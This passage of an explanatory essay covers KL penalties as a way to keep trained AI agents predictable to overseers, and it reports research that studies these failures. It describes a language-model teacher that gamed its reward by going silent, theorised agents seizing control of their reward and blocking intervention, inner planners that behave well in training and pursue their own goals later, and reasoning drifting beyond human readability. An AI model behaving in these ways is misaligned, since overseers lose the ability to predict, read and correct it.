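Collecting more human data hardly helps. The amount of data the imitator has seen affects the limit only because simple events gradually stop being new, so the shortest program that describes an event yet to happen gets longer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and therefore more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

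The theorem gives reason for concern only under some further assumptions. The designers' reward must be flawed in a way that makes nearly maximal reward require something unacceptable. For Cohen and colleagues, this means that an agent acting in the real world would take control of its own reward and stop people from intervening. The planner must also be able to find such a strategy. They consider this setting fairly plausible, but someone could accept the theorem and doubt that nearly maximal reward is always dangerous.

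The imitator is also unrealistic, since no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results, but they argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so its failure should worry people who are trying to make real predictors more careful. It is still unclear how closely a neural network resembles this imitator. A network might give far less probability to a sudden change of behaviour, or far more.

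Other measures of distance can fail too. Cohen and colleagues examine total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let a planner move 10% of its probability to the action with the highest expected reward, even if people never take that action and the anchor is a perfect copy of them. A finite KL divergence from a perfect copy at least guarantees that the planner never does what people never do.

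### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for a similar effect in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and was also the anchor for the teacher. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply's wording was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

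The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token, as in ordinary RLHF, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the teacher discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a set total divergence over the conversation, and gradually raised this budget during training to either 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its teacher got much less reward than the others.

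With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing back, which was scored as neutral and earned the teacher 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, so the teacher could fit many into one conversation and collect 0.5 for each. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to force silence as reliably, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying, with moderate success.

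As in the proof, the teacher used most of its budget in the first few replies. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicted another, so the effect persisted in longer conversations with the same total budget. Empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations at 10 nats, and more common at 20. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token would miss this, because the average falls as the conversation gets longer.

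GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows which teacher it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untrained Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against untrained Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

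The teacher became a worse conversationalist but easier to predict. An overseer who had read a few of its transcripts could forecast the next one almost perfectly. Someone who expected it to talk like a teacher would have been surprised at first, but not once the silences had started. The penalty had not kept it human-like, and it was predictable because the trick it had found was simple.

Cohen and colleagues use the budget of 10 nats to argue that the anchor gives silence more probability than people do. If the anchor were a perfect model of its data, a teacher with that budget could, roughly speaking, follow a pattern found in one conversation in 22,000. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." This is a judgement, since nobody counted. Text from the internet also contains broken transcripts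 and blank templates, so silence may be more common in Mixtral's data than in classrooms. The anchor would then be an accurate model of text but a poor model of teachers, which would be no more reassuring.

The experiment supports the claim that a planner can push an imitator into simple behaviour for a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, whereas the theorem concerns policies that are simple *because* a short program can search for the best one. Cohen and colleagues also say that the language model and its training were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

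### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, is an imitator that is pessimistic about what people might do. It keeps a set of the most plausible programs that could explain the record, instead of averaging over all of them. To choose the set, it ranks the programs by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the *lowest* probability that any program in the set gives it.

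Suppose three programs remain in the set and disagree about three actions.

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Program 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Program 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.70, so with the remaining probability of 0.30 the imitator asks a person what to do. The pessimistic imitator gives C no probability because two plausible programs assign zero probability to a person doing it, whereas an ordinary imitator would give C some probability because Program 3 does.

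If one of the programs in the set describes people correctly, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. A planner's divergence from this imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from people, so a limit on the first also limits the second. This fixes the failure in the coin example. If α is smaller than δ times the correct program's starting weight, that program stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

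To keep this guarantee, the planner sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting. A smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but keeps more programs in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more requests. The requests become rarer over time because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Each time the probability exceeds 10%, it adds at least 0.001 to that sum, so this can happen only a finite number of times. But the requests would tend to come in unfamiliar situations, and a person may not be available or may not know the answer.

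Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. One could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all be wrong in the same cases. The researchers also accept that any such constraint may limit how far a system can surpass people, and claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

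### When the anchor is too sure of itself

Neural networks can also make the opposite mistake of being far too confident about situations that were not in their training data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in experiments with simulated robots, including a hand that learned to open a door. The anchor learned from expert demonstrations to produce, for each situation, an average action, μ_τ, and a standard deviation, σ_τ, which represents how much the experts' actions vary.

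Away from the demonstrations, the standard deviation shrank almost to zero, and it kept shrinking as training continued. It should have grown, because the network had no examples of what an expert would do there. Training rewarded the network only for fitting the demonstrations, so nothing kept its uncertainty sensible elsewhere.

For policies of this kind, the KL penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_\tau)^2}{2\sigma_\tau^2}$$

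where μ_π is the learner's own average action. If the two averages differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when σ_τ is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.05, and 5,000 when it is 0.005. The learner therefore pays a huge penalty for departing from what is little more than a random guess. Rudner and colleagues prove that the training signal also grows without limit as σ_τ shrinks, and they observed slow and unstable learning as a result.

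Setting a minimum for σ_τ stops the numbers from becoming extremely large, but the anchor still pulls the learner towards a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones and becomes less certain the less similar they are. Robots trained with this anchor clearly outperformed the best existing methods on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

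This remedy helps a robot learn, but it creates the weakness that Cohen and colleagues worry about. An anchor with high uncertainty in new situations imposes only a weak penalty there, so the planner follows its own reward. An overconfident anchor restrains the planner more, but may pull it towards an action that no person chose. Neither anchor gives an overseer much reason to expect human-like behaviour in situations outside the record. The pessimistic imitator avoids both problems in theory because it can decline to act.

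### Whether developers still use the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Published training methods have since become more varied, especially for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train these models on problems that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its original version includes a KL penalty.

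Several projects have removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes this as common practice and reports that it allowed larger changes to the model without making training unstable or leading the model to over-optimise the reward. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero because it limits the exploration a model needs to find new ways of reasoning. The model had to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the original model rarely did, so keeping it close to its old habits was an obstacle to improving its capability.

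Other papers still use the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it in the objective but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) applies a penalty in both of the algorithms it compares for training models to answer questions about images. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) turns off GRPO's usual penalty and adds one in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π), on a different set of prompts, where the model is meant to keep its earlier behaviour.

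There is also evidence that removing the penalty can do harm. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were rare, and errors increased during training. The anchor in that experiment was a recent copy of the learner, which had started from scratch, so the penalty steadied the learning but did not make the learner more human-like.

*GUI-Libra* (2026) has a result closer to an overseer's concerns. It trains models to operate apps and websites, and compares their scores on recorded steps with how often they complete whole tasks in live use. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 overall, and agreed significantly better among models trained with a small KL penalty than among those trained without one. The penalty therefore made test scores a better predictor of how often a model succeeds in live use, though the result does not show what the model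 does when it fails.

These recipes come from published research, so they may not reflect what every commercial developer does. They show that developers treat the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable. When a checkable reward makes the penalty unnecessary for stability, many developers weaken or drop it, even if it might have helped oversight.

### Reasoning that people can no longer read

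A reasoning model's chain of thought could help an overseer forecast its next action, but only if people can read it. Training that rewards only final answers does not reward readable reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, reports that early versions often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the more general problem of reasoning that departs from ordinary human language. In one example, a small model trained on school mathematics confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, because it no longer uses the words in their usual sense. They also quote some of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the testing organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." They cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made the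 models considerably worse at their tasks, which suggests that such passages may not be mere noise.

Sullivan and Koller measure drift as KL(P‖π), where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove that training on final answers alone sets no upper limit on this drift, because the model can change its reasoning in any way as long as the answers stay correct. Fine-tuning on fixed examples does set one, since the model has to stay close to those examples. In their experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn something it could not already do. Models trained separately from the same starting model developed different habits, so even a similarly trained model might not be able to read another's reasoning.

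Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may therefore be incompatible with the best performance. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because their measure covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model drifts merely by making fewer mistakes than people. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time has a drift of 1.2 nats, and one that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 3.0, even if both reason in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They also say that the theorem can't be used to work out how much reward a model loses in practice under a given limit, which a developer would need to know.

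The evidence on whether this constraint reduces performance is mixed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller report that penalising this made the reasoning more readable but harmed performance. Mistral's developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. They report that this nearly eliminated the mixing and maintained performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that excluding very unlikely tokens in the same way during sampling and training kept the model's language consistent.

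It is hard to say how much a KL penalty would add. The usual form, KL(π‖τ), penalises gibberish heavily at first because the anchor gives it a very low probability. But the silent teacher shows that an anchor conditioned on the earlier text soon gives a strange pattern a higher probability, which weakens the penalty. A bonus for consistent language doesn't weaken like this, though it doesn't penalise English words whose meaning has changed.

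### Is imitation itself safe?

If optimisation makes the anchor unreliable, a designer could leave out the optimisation and use the imitator alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

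David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried in 2019 that the imitator might learn the wrong kind of planning. People plan, so a good imitator has to represent planning somehow. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would, with all their habits and limits". An imitator biased towards simple explanations might then learn the first rule from cases where people happened to act optimally. In a similar case later, it would pursue the goal far more effectively than any person could, perhaps by dangerous means.

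Cohen and Hutter reply that the human record contradicts the simple rule. If optimal planning means taking over the world to make sure of success, nobody has ever planned optimally, and even people's most thorough efforts look nothing like that. An imitator's model of people also has to fit the whole record, and a rule that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few is more complicated than a rule that they always act like people.

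Cohen made an earlier version of this reply in an online discussion. Krueger called it a very good argument but was not sure that it was decisive. He thought it fit an ideal statistical learner better than a neural network, because networks often seem to learn a general idea suddenly and refine it later. A network might learn to plan first and only afterwards learn that people plan briefly, lazily and within limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Krueger also allowed that an imitator's mistakes might be relatively harmless.

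Cohen and Hutter answer a similar objection by arguing that training scores a model by how well it explains the data, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that improves the explanation. This is persuasive for situations in the record, but for other situations there may never be any data that forces the network to learn the limits.

Another argument, from 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner could arise inside the imitator, behave well during training to protect itself, and pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation another part of the network produced. A fixed "yes" would do that job equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner with something simpler. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

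Cohen and Hutter's optimism is consistent with their theorem about new events. In the 20-bit example, an imitator acting alone would switch to maximising U about once in every million times the event happened. The imitator is safe because this dangerous behaviour is rare, but a planner held close to it can search for that behaviour and choose it deliberately, which removes the protection. If real imitators behave like the ideal one, even a one-in-a-million rate could matter for a system with many millions of users.

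An imitation of a person is also only as safe as that person. Someone who is sensible at work might behave badly with unusual power or under unfamiliar pressure, and a faithful imitator would do the same. Imitators may also be developed too late to help, because copying people accurately requires a detailed model of them, while a planner could become dangerous with only a rough model of people.

### Optimising on top of imitation

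Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that pure imitation would be too limited to replace more dangerous systems. People spend months working out ideas that nobody has had before, and he doubts that a system trained only to imitate could do this. If designers add a way for it to keep learning, it is no longer a pure imitator, so the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies.

He illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose an agent learns from players who are always kind to the ghosts, and then keeps training to increase its score. It will soon stop being kind, because kindness earns no points.

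A KL penalty is meant to prevent this. As with betrayal in Diplomacy, though, it works only while the extra points from eating a ghost are small compared with λ. It also requires an anchor that still predicts kindness in the new situations a stronger player reaches.

The person whose plan Byrnes criticised replied that an imitator could learn as people do. With better methods, it could imitate someone over months, including how that person's understanding grows, and would never need another objective. Byrnes finds this implausible. He compares it to showing a network how AlphaZero improved from a beginner to an Elo of 2500, and expecting it to continue to 3500 by imitation alone. His opponent thought a future imitator could do that if it could also play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. No experiment has settled the disagreement.

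Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that designers will optimise and proposes a better anchor. People would take over the AI's unfinished work and continue it as well and as safely as they could. Designers would penalise the AI for departing from what those people would do. He argues that this discourages actions that look highly abnormal to people, and that such actions are probably more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward. He is less keen on using an ordinary text predictor as the anchor, because it might be much less capable than people or have hidden aims.

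Greenblatt's proposal partly addresses the problem of new situations, because its human examples come from situations the AI has reached. It still relies on a trained model of those people, so Cohen and colleagues' objection applies wherever that model is unsure. A critic objected that the proposal would keep the AI near human ability and would need a continuing supply of capable people, which developers may not have when the AI is doing advanced research. He said that cheap access to such people might change his mind.

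Cohen and Hutter would probably agree with Byrnes about the main danger. They explicitly exclude long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible from their case for imitation, and they want regulators to restrict those planners while treating imitators more lightly. A planner with a KL penalty falls between the two categories. With a heavy penalty, it inherits much of the imitator's safety, along with its limits. As the penalty weight λ falls, the planner's safety depends more on the accuracy of its reward and on how the anchor behaves in situations the human data doesn't cover.
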